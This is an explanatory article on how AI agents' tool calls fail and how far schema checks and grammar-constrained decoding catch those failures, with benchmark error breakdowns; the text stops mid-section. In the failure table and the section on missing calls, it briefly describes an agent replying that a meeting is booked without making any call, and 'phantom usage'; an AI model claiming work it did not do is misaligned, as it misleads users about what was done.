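# Malformed and Well-Formed but Wrong Tool Calls in AI Agents, and What Schema Checks Catch

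## How a tool call is made and how it can fail

A large language model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, based on all the text before it. Text alone cannot put a meeting in a calendar or change a record in a database. An AI agent is a language model inside a larger program that gives it tools, which are functions that fetch information or act on other systems. The program runs the model repeatedly until the task ends. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Ordinary software then reads the request, checks it and runs the function.

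A faulty tool call can do harm that a faulty sentence cannot, such as sending an invitation to the wrong person or issuing a refund twice. Software can stop malformed calls before they run, but other faulty calls are well formed and do the wrong thing.

### From the request to the result

Suppose a user types "Book a 30-minute meeting with Leo on 8 December 2026 at 10:00" into an assistant that has a single tool, `create_calendar_event`, which the developer has already declared. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a tool declaration contains the function's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The declaration below adapts one that Ray (2026) used in *The Constraint Tax* to test small models.

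```json
{
  "name": "create_calendar_event",
  "description": "Book a meeting in the user's calendar.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "attendee": {"description": "Person to invite", "type": "string"},
      "duration_minutes": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
      "start_time": {"description": "24-hour clock", "type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{2}:\\d{2}$"},
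      "date": {"description": "Year, month, day", "type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}$"}
    },
    "required": ["attendee", "date", "start_time", "duration_minutes"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text data format in which braces enclose an object and a colon separates each field's name from its value. The part under `parameters` is written in JSON Schema, a standard way to declare which fields, types and values a JSON object may have. This schema requires four fields and allows no others. The date must have the form 2026-12-08 and the time the form 10:00, the duration must be a whole number of at least 1, and the attendee can be any string of characters.

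The application sends the user's message and the declaration to the model together. At this stage the schema is simply more text for the model to read: according to OpenAI, its service inserts declarations into the system message, the standing instructions at the head of the prompt, and bills them as input tokens. The model then produces either an ordinary reply or a call. A correct call names `create_calendar_event` and gives these arguments:

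```json
{"attendee": "Leo", "date": "2026-12-08", "start_time": "10:00", "duration_minutes": 30}
```

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own"; the developer's application runs the tools that the developer has made. In OpenAI's interface the arguments arrive as a string, so a parser must first turn them into a data object. A schema validator then compares the object with the tool's declaration. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, requires servers to validate every input (*Tools*, 2026). MCP's TypeScript kit does so before any of the tool's own code runs, so a call that passes "California" to a field with a two-character limit never reaches the tool.

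If the call passes, the tool runs. The calendar function looks up Leo, creates the event and returns a confirmation. The application sends the confirmation back to the model with an identifier tying it to the call. The model can then call another tool or finish. Sigdel and Baral (2026) formalize this loop in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*. Their agent has at most *B* steps, and at each step it emits either a tool call or a final answer, which ends the run.

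Errors return to the model by the same route. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, developers should return a failed call's error message with a flag that marks it as an error, and Claude models will retry an invalid request two or three times, with corrections, before apologising to the user. A rejected call therefore often adds only a step or two, but an undetected error does not trigger a retry.

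### Five faulty outcomes for one request

| What the model produces | Class of failure | First component able to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| `{"attendee": "Leo", "date": "2026-12-08", "start_time": "10:00", "duration_minutes": 30` | Syntactic failure | Parser |
| `{"attendee": "Leo", "date": "2026-12-08", "start_time": "10:00"}` | Schema violation | Schema validator |
| `{"attendee": "Leo Hartmann", "date": "2026-12-08", "start_time": "10:00", "duration_minutes": 30}`, with no such person in the directory | Execution failure | The tool |
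| `{"attendee": "Leo", "date": "2026-12-08", "start_time": "10:00", "duration_minutes": 180}` | Semantic failure | Only a person or a check that has the user's request to compare |
| No call, and the reply "Your meeting with Leo is booked." | Semantic failure | Only a person or a check that has the user's request to compare |

A **syntactic failure** is a call that the parser cannot read. The example in the table lacks its closing brace. A missing quotation mark also causes this failure, as does a length limit that cuts off the output halfway through an argument.

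A **schema violation** is a call that parses but does not match the declaration. Here the duration is missing. The model could also have written `"30 minutes"` where the schema requires an integer, added an undeclared field, or called an undeclared tool named `schedule_meeting`. The validator can catch all of these using only the call and the declaration. Under JSON Schema (2020), the edition that MCP applies by default, a document is valid when it satisfies every constraint in the schema.

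*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats a schema as describing a set of documents and a validator as testing whether an input belongs to that set. Validation keywords may accept or reject an input only on the basis of the schema and the input itself. Any check against outside data is a separate mechanism, which the draft leaves out of scope. So "Leo Hartmann" is valid where the schema requires a string, and a conforming validator may not consult the company directory to see whether such a person exists.

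An **execution failure** is a schema-valid call that the tool refuses or cannot complete. For example, the calendar function searches the directory, finds no Leo Hartmann and returns an error. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal to amend MCP, describes a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. A schema can require the format dd/mm/yyyy but not a future date, because that depends on the day of the call. In August 2025, 12/12/2024 therefore passes validation and the tool rejects it. Under the older rules, many applications kept such errors from the model. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor typically sent the same past date three times. If the model sees the message "Dates must be in the future" and the current date, it has the information it needs to correct the call.

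The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now classifies wrongly formatted dates and out-of-range values as "tool execution errors", along with outages and breaches of business rules. If a server log sorts errors by the protocol's labels, many schema violations will therefore appear as execution failures.

A **semantic failure** is a schema-valid call that is wrong for the task, or a wrong decision about whether to call a tool at all. The 180-minute meeting is a real case that Ray recorded in an experiment with a small model. The date, time, attendee and topic were correct, but the duration was six times too long. The duration still satisfied the schema, which required an integer of at least 1. Adding a maximum of 120 minutes would stop this call, but it would also block legitimate three-hour workshops and still allow a wrong value of 45 or 60. Ray's test program caught the error because it had the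 correct arguments for every request to compare against. A calendar in real use has no such reference, so the user finds the error on opening it.

The same model error can cause an execution failure or a semantic failure, depending on the data the tool finds. Suppose the user means Leo Brandt, but the model makes up the surname Hartmann. If the directory has no Leo Hartmann, the tool returns an error and the model can try again. If a Leo Hartmann works in another department, the tool sends the invitation to the wrong person and reports success.

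### When the agent makes no call

In the table's last case, the model makes no call, so the parser and the validator have nothing to inspect. The application receives what looks like a normal final answer, and the loop ends. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) uses the term "phantom usage" for one version of this, in which the agent's reasoning mentions using a tool but no call follows. Agents also make the opposite mistake of calling a tool when none is needed. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark that assigns each response a single label, has separate labels for skipping a necessary tool and for calling a tool on a task that needs none. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, also test whether models abstain from calling. OpenAI's interface has a setting that requires the model to call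 at least one function, which prevents it from answering without a call but also forces a needless call whenever the right response was plain text.

Missing calls are common, so leaving them out changes any count of failures. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) examined a sample of failures to start a tool call, the most common error among the smaller models it tested. In about 68% of the sample, the agent answered in prose without making a call, and in about 32% it attempted a call but produced something invalid. The share with no call ranged from about 89% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to about 55% for Functionary-Small. In *MANTRA* (2026), which tests whether agents follow procedures in a manual, missing required calls accounted for 49–67% of failures in each domain. Those figures probably overstate how often agents omitted the call, because the benchmark also counts a call as missing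 when the agent used the right tool with arguments that do not match.

### The schema-catchable share

The syntactic failures and schema violations are the ones that a check against the declaration can stop. Their proportion of all failures is the schema-catchable share:

$$
\text{schema-catchable share} = \frac{N_{\text{syntactic}} + N_{\text{schema}}}{N_{\text{syntactic}} + N_{\text{schema}} + N_{\text{execution}} + N_{\text{semantic}}}
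$$

All four numbers must come from the same count, and each failed call is counted once, under the first check it fails. A call with a missing duration and the wrong Leo is therefore counted as a schema violation. If the duration were filled in, the same call would count as a semantic failure.

The share of failures that a schema check can catch may fall while the agent gets no better, as a pilot experiment by Sigdel and Baral shows. They gave a very small model (half a billion parameters) eight software-debugging tasks, describing the tools either in prose or in JSON Schema, with the same information in both. With prose, an average run contained 5.39 invalid calls, 0.54 execution failures and 0.93 semantically wrong calls, so the schema-catchable share was 5.39 / 6.86, or about 79%. With schemas the averages were 3.72, 0.00 and 3.03, and the share fell to about 55%. The total barely changed,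 from 6.86 failures per run to 6.75, because the schemas turned some invalid calls into valid but useless ones. The step budgets averaged seven, so nearly every step went wrong under either description, and no run solved its task. The model is too weak to show the typical size of the share. The semantic count also leaves out calls the agent should have made but skipped, so the true share would be somewhat lower.

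Published error counts seldom use these four classes, so the errors must be re-sorted with some care. Sigdel and Baral merge syntactic failures and schema violations into "interface misuse", which does not change the schema-catchable share. The survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an earlier scheme with seven types. Invalid output formatting, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invented function names are schema-catchable, while too few calls and repeated calls are semantic. Wrong argument values could be either, since a schema with a list of allowed values will catch some of them. Other schemes mix schema-catchable and semantic errors in one category. The "Tool-Skip" label in *ToolFailBench* covers any response without a valid executed call, so it does not distinguish a missing brace from a missing call. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment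 Interaction* groups JSON errors with searches that run properly and find nothing.

The benefit of better validation depends on how common each class of failure is in practice, for current models and for tasks of one call or many. Better validation would address most failures if a schema check can catch most of them, but even a perfect validator would miss most failures if they are mainly semantic.

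Many providers offer a strict mode, which constrains the model's output during writing and is meant to make tool arguments conform to the schema. The documentation of the open-source serving program vLLM, *Tool Calling*, promises only a parsable call, "not a high-quality one". Ray's 180-minute meeting came from a model writing under this kind of constraint. The constraint might also alter the content of the call, and whether it changes the reasoning behind the arguments is a separate question from how many malformed calls it prevents.

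## How a strict schema is enforced while the model writes

Developers have three ways to make a model's tool calls match the schema. They can rely on the model's training and the tool declaration in the prompt. They can check each finished call and send any errors back for another attempt. They can also have the software that runs the model block every token that would break the schema, which prevents invalid calls. An application can use all three.

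### Prompting, retrying and constraining

A model guided only by its training and the tool's declaration usually writes a call that matches the declaration, because it learned the format from many examples. However, nothing prevents it from writing one that doesn't match. OpenAI describes calls made this way as "best effort".

Some providers also enforce a weaker rule. OpenAI's older JSON mode helps a model write valid JSON but does not guarantee that the JSON fits a particular schema, according to *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* states that JSON mode is always on during function calling. An OpenAI model outside strict mode should therefore seldom write invalid JSON, but it can still omit the duration of a meeting or add a field that the tool does not have.

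Validating a call and retrying on failure requires another run of the model for each rejected attempt, and that run can fail too. But the developer can use any validator, including one that looks up names in a directory, which no grammar can do.

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents schema errors instead of detecting them afterward. It has to run inside the generation loop, where the software can change the probability of every possible next token. An application that receives only finished text from a provider cannot use this method itself, so it depends on the provider's strict mode.

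### From schema to mask

The work begins before the model writes anything, when the software translates the schema into a formal grammar. Take a reduced version of the calendar tool with a single field:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"duration_minutes": {"type": "integer"}},
  "required": ["duration_minutes"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Leaving aside optional spaces, its grammar needs two rules:

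```
call    → '{"duration_minutes":' integer '}'
integer → '-'? ( '0' | [1-9] [0-9]* )
```

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) gives the standard definition of a grammar, which has placeholders (here `call` and `integer`), characters that appear in the final text, rules for replacing the placeholders, and a start symbol (`call`). The grammar's language is the set of all strings that the rules can produce from the start symbol. In this example, the language contains `{"duration_minutes":30}` and `{"duration_minutes":-4}` but not `{"duration_minutes":"30"}`.

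The software then compiles the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text one character at a time and tracks its position in the grammar. Each position allows only certain next characters. After `{"duration_minutes":` the next character must be a digit or a minus sign, and after `30` it must be another digit or the closing brace. Schemas with unlimited nesting also need a stack, which records the brackets that are still open.

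One token may hold several characters or span two parts of the grammar, as `30}` does. At each step the software therefore has to find the allowed set, which is every token in the model's vocabulary that the automaton could read from its current position. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, so fast implementations compute much of this in advance.

The mask sets the probability of every token outside the allowed set to zero, and the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Lee and colleagues write this as a proportion; with the rescaling sum written out, it is

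$$
p_{\text{GCD}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}, G) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ valid under } G]}{\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ valid under } G]}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at step $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $p$ is the model's own probability, $G$ is the grammar and $V$ is the vocabulary. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. The software draws a token from the new distribution, moves the automaton forward and repeats until the object is complete.

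The table works through three tokens for a user who asked for a 30-minute meeting. The probabilities are invented for the example.

| Text so far | Candidate token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"duration_minutes":` | `"` | 0.60 | 0 |
| | `30` | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| | `180` | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| | `half` | 0.05 | 0 |
| `{"duration_minutes":30` | ` minutes` | 0.45 | 0 |
| | `}` | 0.40 | 0.89 |
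| | `,` | 0.10 | 0 |
| | `0` | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| `{"duration_minutes":30}` | end of output | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| | a line of commentary | 0.30 | 0 |

At the first position, the model favours a quotation mark, which would begin the string "30 minutes". The schema requires an integer, so the mask removes the quotation mark and the word `half`. The two remaining numbers had a combined probability of 0.35, and dividing each one's probability by 0.35 gives 0.71 and 0.29. At the second position, the mask removes the comma because it would open another field, which the schema forbids. The mask raises the probability that the model follows `{"duration_minutes":` with exactly `30}` from about 10% (0.25 × 0.40) to about 63%.

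The mask also makes wrong numbers more likely. Another `0` after `30` would make the meeting 300 minutes long, which is still a valid integer, and the probability of that `0` rises from 5% to 11%. The mask's only information about the user's request comes from the model's own probabilities.

Lee and colleagues call the procedure myopic because it rules out tokens that would immediately break the grammar without accounting for where the remaining tokens lead. The alternative is to choose among complete valid outputs in proportion to the model's original probability for each. Nobody can do that exactly with a practical amount of computation, but researchers have proposed several approximations. The choice between the two methods can change the model's answer as well as its format.

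The prompt still matters when a mask restricts the model's tokens. OpenAI warns that a model in JSON mode with no instruction to write JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. JSON permits whitespace between its elements, so those tokens are legal. Lee and colleagues found that the output was incoherent when a grammar was active but the prompt did not mention the format, so they left that condition out of their experiments.

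### Where the guarantee stops

If the model finishes its output under a grammar that captures the whole schema, the call parses, contains every required field with the right type, and contains nothing undeclared. This eliminates both classes of failure that a schema check can catch, but execution failures and semantic failures can still occur.

The first condition for a valid call is that the model finishes writing it. A mask controls which token may come next, but it cannot ensure that the model finishes before the length limit, so a call cut off there is a syntactic failure even in strict mode. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* advises developers to retry with a higher limit.

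A refusal on safety grounds also takes precedence over the schema. Anthropic returns such a response with an ordinary success code and a stop reason of `refusal`, bills the tokens, and warns that the text may not match the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. A program that parses responses without first checking for a refusal will log the refusal as a syntactic failure. Anthropic says a schema field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

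Each provider also supports only part of JSON Schema, and the parts differ. The full calendar declaration uses `minimum` for the duration and `pattern` for the date and time. OpenAI supports both keywords. Anthropic accepts simple patterns but rejects `minimum` with an error. Google's *Structured outputs* lists `minimum` among its supported keywords but not `pattern`. A developer who deletes `minimum` to satisfy Anthropic gets a grammar that allows durations of 0 and −30, and needs an ordinary validator to catch them. The developer can instead list the allowed values. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* does this in a flight-search example that limits the number of passengers to the integers 1 to 10, so the model cannot request an eleventh.

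The grammar can also be narrower than the schema. Field order has no meaning in a JSON object, so a validator accepts any order, but constrained output has a fixed one. OpenAI follows the order in the schema, while Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones. If a developer puts an optional `notes` field first so that the model can work something out before filling in the required fields, Anthropic's models will still write the notes after the values they were supposed to inform.

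In one documented case, the grammar permits output that the schema does not. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of values in a fixed list, so where a schema allows "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" with no error and a normal stop reason. A validator that compares strings exactly will reject that call, even though strict mode was on.

Strict mode can also push a model towards making something up. OpenAI notes that the model always tries to fit the schema and may invent content when the input is unrelated to it. If `attendee` is a required string and the user has named nobody, every valid call must still include a string for `attendee`. The developer can make this less likely by allowing `null`.

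### How many real schemas a decoder can handle

Constrained decoding can guarantee that output matches a schema only if the decoder can process that schema. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested popular implementations of grammar-constrained decoding on 9,558 JSON schemas from real use, and some covered as little as 50% of them. The study also tested a simpler method, in which a validator checks the output and sends its error messages back to the model. This method covered 95% of the schemas, typically adding one to three seconds per schema.

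The study traces the gap to several causes. Grammar-constrained decoding can in theory express only context-free grammars, in which the rule for expanding a placeholder is the same wherever the placeholder appears. Real schemas often need more. For example, if every item in an array must be different, whether an item is legal depends on all the earlier ones. Implementations also have problems with context-free grammars, because tokens do not line up with grammar boundaries (the `30}` problem) and the number of states in the automaton can explode as a schema grows.

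The 50% figure is the bottom of the range, and many tool declarations are far simpler than the harder schemas in the collection. A developer whose tools all resemble the calendar function may never encounter the gap. The 95% figure may overstate how well retrying works because, according to the study, models have seen a great deal of JSON Schema in training and might do worse with a rarer format. Even so, the result undercuts the assumption that the more elaborate method is always more reliable. It concerns only schemas the decoder cannot cover. When the decoder does cover a schema, masking makes violations impossible, while retrying only makes them less likely to remain.

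Constrained decoding adds a delay the first time a schema is used, because Anthropic compiles each new schema before the model starts to write. It stops trying to compile a schema after 180 seconds. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but has to compile the schema again if its structure changes.

### What the providers promise now

In OpenAI's API, a developer sets `strict` to true for each function, which OpenAI recommends always doing. The schema must then mark every field as required and forbid undeclared fields in every object. An optional field must be written as a required field that can be `null`. If the schema breaks these rules, OpenAI rejects the request.

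If a developer leaves out the `strict` setting, OpenAI may enforce the same tool declaration in one interface but not in another. The newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema to strict form and falls back to best-effort calling if it cannot. The only sign of this fallback is that the tool comes back in the response with `strict` set to false. The older Chat Completions interface is non-strict by default.

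OpenAI also lets developers supply their own grammar for tools that take free text, and enforces it with a program called LLGuidance. OpenAI advises keeping these grammars simple, because a badly fitting one can lead the model to produce very long or repetitive output that is syntactically valid but semantically wrong.

Anthropic makes the strongest claim for tool calls. With strict mode on, the inputs match the schema, the tool name always exists, and developers have "no need to validate and retry". That last claim goes too far, because Anthropic itself lists exceptions for refusals, truncation and capitalisation. Anthropic also limits the total complexity of a request. Strict tools can have at most 24 optional parameters between them, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. Four tools with six optional parameters each reach that limit. Anthropic suggests using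 strict mode for tools where a violation would do real damage and relying on the model for simpler ones, so an agent with many tools will often run some of them without any guarantee.

Google's announcement, *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, said the structured outputs feature would "guarantee adherence" to a schema. In Google's current guide, the schema applies to the model's final reply, and function calling is a separate feature. The guide also tells developers to validate values in their own code and to prepare for output that fits the schema but is semantically incorrect.

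| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the promise | Arguments of strict functions; formatted replies | Names and inputs of strict tools; formatted replies | Formatted replies |
| Conditions on the schema | All fields required, no undeclared fields | No undeclared fields, no recursion | Supported keywords only |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes, except in fine-tuned models | No | Yes |
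| Size limits | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters, 16 parameters with union types | May reject very large or deeply nested schemas |
| Stated exceptions | Refusals, truncated output, several calls at once from a fine-tuned model | Refusals, truncated output, capitalisation of listed values; no strict mode for the computer and browser toolsets | Correctness of values |

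### Why capable models still break schemas

Strict enforcement may remain necessary even as models improve. In July 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher reported in *Better Models* (2026) that two newer Claude models made a tool-call error that older ones did not. He was working on Pi, a coding agent whose editing tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with exactly two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, then among Anthropic's newest models, sometimes added a field that did not exist, and Pi rejected the call.

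Ronacher collected many different invented fields, including `requireUnique`, `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. In the invalid calls he inspected, the text to find and the text to insert were correct to the byte, so the edits would have worked if the calls had not violated the schema.

A fresh request to edit a file never produced the fault. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's transcripts, in which the model had already read files, diagnosed a problem and begun a multi-line edit. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Strict mode eliminated the failures in his runs.

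Strict mode works so well here because of the mask. The stray fields appeared just after the model had closed a replacement string several hundred tokens long, when it could write either a closing brace or a comma. The schema permits no further field, so the mask blocks the comma.

Ronacher thinks the fault comes from training. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, has a flat editing tool with an old string, a new string and an optional flag for replacing every occurrence. He found from the program's compressed code that it accepts alternative field names, converts types, repairs broken characters and silently drops unknown fields. If Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning in a similar environment, a slightly malformed call still completes the task and earns the reward, so training would do little to remove stray fields. The model would also have learned that an edit may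 carry one extra option. In Pi's unfamiliar format, where it has no trained name for that option, it would make up a new name each time.

The hypothesis fits the pattern well, including the variety of the names and the absence of the fault in older models. The OpenAI coding models that Ronacher tested did not show the fault either. But he had no access to Anthropic's training environments, and the 20% comes from one session with one tool, without a stated number of trials. His figures also do not cover the models Anthropic has released since. In *Better Models*, Simon Willison (2026) concludes that independent agents such as Pi may need several editing tools and have to pick the one that suits the user's model, because Claude's editing tool searches for text and replaces it, while OpenAI trains its models on one that applies patches.

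Small models also fall back on familiar forms, though they tend to get the tool's name wrong. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that call plausible tools missing from the list they were given. They suspected that the models were reverting to naming conventions from their training data, so they changed the tools' names instead of the models. They gave the model only each tool's description, asked it for a name 32 times, and adopted the suggestion that had the most near-identical spellings among the others. A lookup table translated the new names back to the real ones.

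On MetaTool, a benchmark of tool selection, the renaming cut invented names by 80% for Llama 3.1 8B and confusion between tools with similar functions by 24%. On a second benchmark, RoTBench, it raised the same model's accuracy at choosing a tool from 58.1% to 68.6%. Conventional fine-tuning on about 2,500 MetaTool examples raised that accuracy only to 61.0%, and twice as many examples raised it only to 59.1%. However, with the renaming, one 3-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at tasks that need several tools. Gains were smaller over whole tasks in a simulated shop, where the agent dealt with a customer over many turns. Errors from invented names fell from 115 to 98, and the share of tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

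The same researchers also tried masking, with a schema that allowed only real tool names. On RoTBench, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.5% to 78.1%, a far larger gain than renaming gave that model. Results on MetaTool were mixed. Masking an invented name makes the model write a real one, but not necessarily the right one. Removing the stray field was enough for Opus 4.8 because it already had the correct edit.

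## What share of single-call errors a schema catches

Masking helps more when more of a model's errors are syntactic failures or schema violations. These errors are easiest to count in a test where each request needs one call, because the test's designers can write down the right answer in advance. On the standard benchmark of this kind, a schema check appears able to catch about half the errors of good open-weight models. On a larger set of only Python tools, the share falls to between a sixth and a quarter for three of the five models tested. For commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the nearest available figure is about a tenth.

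### How BFCL marks a call

The standard benchmark is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). According to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, its first version tested simple, parallel and multiple function calls, and later versions added multi-turn and agentic tasks. Patil and colleagues designed the first group of tests to work without running the functions, so the tests can cover thousands of functions. A program parses the model's answer into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values, and compares the tree with a reference answer.

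The reference lists every acceptable value for each argument. For the calendar request, with an optional `location` field added to the tool, it would look like this:

```json
{"create_calendar_event": {
  "attendee": ["Leo"],
  "date": ["2026-12-08"],
  "start_time": ["10:00"],
  "duration_minutes": [30],
  "location": ["", "Room 4"]
}}
```

The empty string means the model may leave the argument out. Meta's Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for AI applications, contains a port of the checker that shows the order of the tests. The checker stops at the first fault and reports only that one.

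| What the checker tests | Error it reports | Would a schema validator reject the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output parse? | Invalid syntax | Yes if the call is garbled; no if the model answered in prose |
| Does the function's name match the reference? | Wrong function name | Only if no declared tool has that name |
| Are the required arguments present? | Missing required parameter | Yes |
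| Do the declaration and the reference both contain this argument? | Unexpected parameter | Only if the declaration lacks it |
| Does the value have the right type? | Type error | Yes for Python tools; doubtful for Java and JavaScript |
| Does the value match an accepted one? | Value error | Only if the schema restricts the values |
| Is an optional argument absent although the reference demands it? | Missing optional parameter | No |

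BFCL's labels therefore do not exactly match schema violations. The checker also does not enforce some rules that a schema can express. It converts strings to lower case and removes spaces, hyphens, slashes, full stops and a few other characters before comparing them, so the date 2026/12/08 passes although the calendar tool's `pattern` would reject it. But it counts a sensible paraphrase as a wrong value, such as "New York City" where the reference has only "New York".

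### Eighteen open-weight models

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran 18 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 BFCL items each, to train probes that detect faulty calls from a model's internal activity. The items include 400 with a single Python tool, 100 with a Java tool, 50 with a JavaScript tool, and 200 that ask the model to pick the right tool from several. The researchers labeled each answer as correct or as one of six kinds of error.

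The most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, got 91.20% of the items right. Its errors, as percentages of all items, were 4.12 for incorrect values, 2.80 for type errors, 1.07 for syntax errors, 0.27 for missing parameters, 0.27 for invented tool or parameter names and 0.26 for unnecessary calls. A schema check can catch syntax errors, type errors, missing parameters and invented names:

$$
\frac{1.07 + 2.80 + 0.27 + 0.27}{8.79} = \frac{4.41}{8.79} \approx 50\%
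$$

In whole calls, that is 33 of 66 errors. The same calculation gives about 43% for Qwen3-8B (4.79 of 11.18 points) and about 84% for Llama-3.1-8B (39.47 of 46.94 points).

| Model | Errors in 750 items | Schema-catchable errors | Share | Errors on Java and JavaScript items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B | 66 | 33 | 50% | 48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 38 | 48% | 54 |
| xLAM-2-70B | 81 | 35 | 43% | 48 |
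| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 36 | 43% | 59 |
| Phi-4 | 108 | 80 | 74% | 60 |
| Falcon3-7B | 120 | 42 | 35% | 71 |
| Granite-20B-code | 318 | 283 | 89% | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 352 | 296 | 84% | 63 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 647 | 617 | 95% | 143 |

Across all 18 models, the share ranges from 35% to 95%, with a median of about 56%. It is highest for the three models that fail most often. Gemma-3-1B, the smallest, wrote output the parser could not read on 52% of the items.

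Granite-20B-code answered 91.5% of the items correctly when it had to choose among several Python tools, but only 37.75% when it had just one. Most of its errors were syntax errors. Since the model did well on the harder task, the cause may be a mismatch between its output format and the parser. A strict grammar would probably fix such errors, but they are weak evidence of how well the model uses tools.

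Llama Stack's port labels any answer its parser cannot read "invalid syntax", including a prose reply without a call. A missing call is a semantic failure, so this label can overstate the share of errors a schema catches. If all eight of watt-tool-70B's syntax errors were prose replies, its share would drop from 50% to 38%.

The test also doesn't cover calls made when no tool is needed, because all 750 items require one. Including items that need no tool would add errors that are nearly all schema-valid, which would lower the share a schema catches.

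### Are the Java and JavaScript type errors real?

Java and JavaScript items make up a fifth of the test but account for 48 of watt-tool-70B's 66 errors and 59 of Qwen3-8B's 84. No model scored above 66% on the Java items, though the best reached 97.5% on single Python tools.

For these items, the checker requires every argument to arrive as a string, which it then converts to the Java or JavaScript type. Suppose a Java tool declares its `timeout` argument as an integer. If a model writes `{"timeout": 30}`, the checker returns a type error stating that it expected a string and got an integer. A JSON Schema validator using the same declaration would accept the call.

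The error is a schema violation only if the declaration given to the model specifies a string. In that case, strict mode would force the model to put 30 in quotation marks, and the error would disappear. But a developer whose tools take ordinary JSON numbers would never see this error.

IBM's *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) raises the related concern that the Java and JavaScript categories test whether a model knows the language's syntax, for example how to create an object. A schema cannot catch those syntax errors either, since a badly written Java object inside a string is still a string.

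The published error types are not split by language, so nobody can simply delete the Java and JavaScript items and recalculate. The totals do set some limits:

- **Llama-3.1-8B** made 289 errors on Python items and only 63 on the others. Even if all 63 were schema-catchable, the remaining 233 catchable errors must have come from Python items. The share on Python alone is therefore at least 81%.
- **Qwen3-8B** made 25 errors on Python items. Of its 36 catchable errors, 31 were type errors. If those all came from Java and JavaScript, at most five catchable errors remain for Python, or 20%.
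- **watt-tool-70B** made 18 errors on Python items. On the same assumption, at most 12 were catchable, or 67%. Without the assumption, the true figure could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The assumption about type errors is plausible for Qwen3-8B, which made almost none on a much larger set of Python tools, but there is no such evidence for watt-tool-70B.

### The larger Python set

Yeats and colleagues also tested five of the 8-billion-parameter models on 35,781 requests from Glaive, a public collection of function-calling examples. They kept only requests whose reference answer is a single call with arguments and converted these to BFCL's format.

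| Model | Errors on Glaive | Schema-catchable part | Share on Glaive | Share on BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.61% | 1.05 points | 16% | 43% |
| Hermes-2-Pro | 5.48% | 0.96 points | 18% | 40% |
| Hermes-3 | 5.07% | 1.23 points | 24% | 54% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 5.05% | 2.16 points | 43% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.22% | 22.00 points | 78% | 84% |

Type errors explain most of the difference. Qwen3-8B made them on 4.13% of BFCL items but on 0.03% of Glaive requests, or about 11 calls in nearly 36,000. Glaive may differ from BFCL in other ways, but a gap this large is consistent with BFCL's type errors coming mostly from its Java and JavaScript items.

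Perfect schema enforcement on Glaive would lower the error rate at most from 6.61% to 5.56% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.22% to 6.22% for Llama-3.1-8B. These limits assume that every repaired call also has the right content.

Extra training on tool calls can reduce Llama-3.1-8B's errors without a grammar. Hermes-3 starts from the same base model but has this training, and its type error rate on Glaive was 0.06%, compared with 19.14% for Llama. Its rate of incorrect values was also lower, at 2.80% compared with 6.21%. The training went with a much larger drop in the errors that a schema catches than in those it misses, so a schema catches a smaller share of the errors made by a model trained on tool calls. Yeats and colleagues caution that models differ in many ways besides this kind of training.

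### One label for each call

Because the checker stops at the first fault, a call with several faults gets one label. This pushes the result in two directions.

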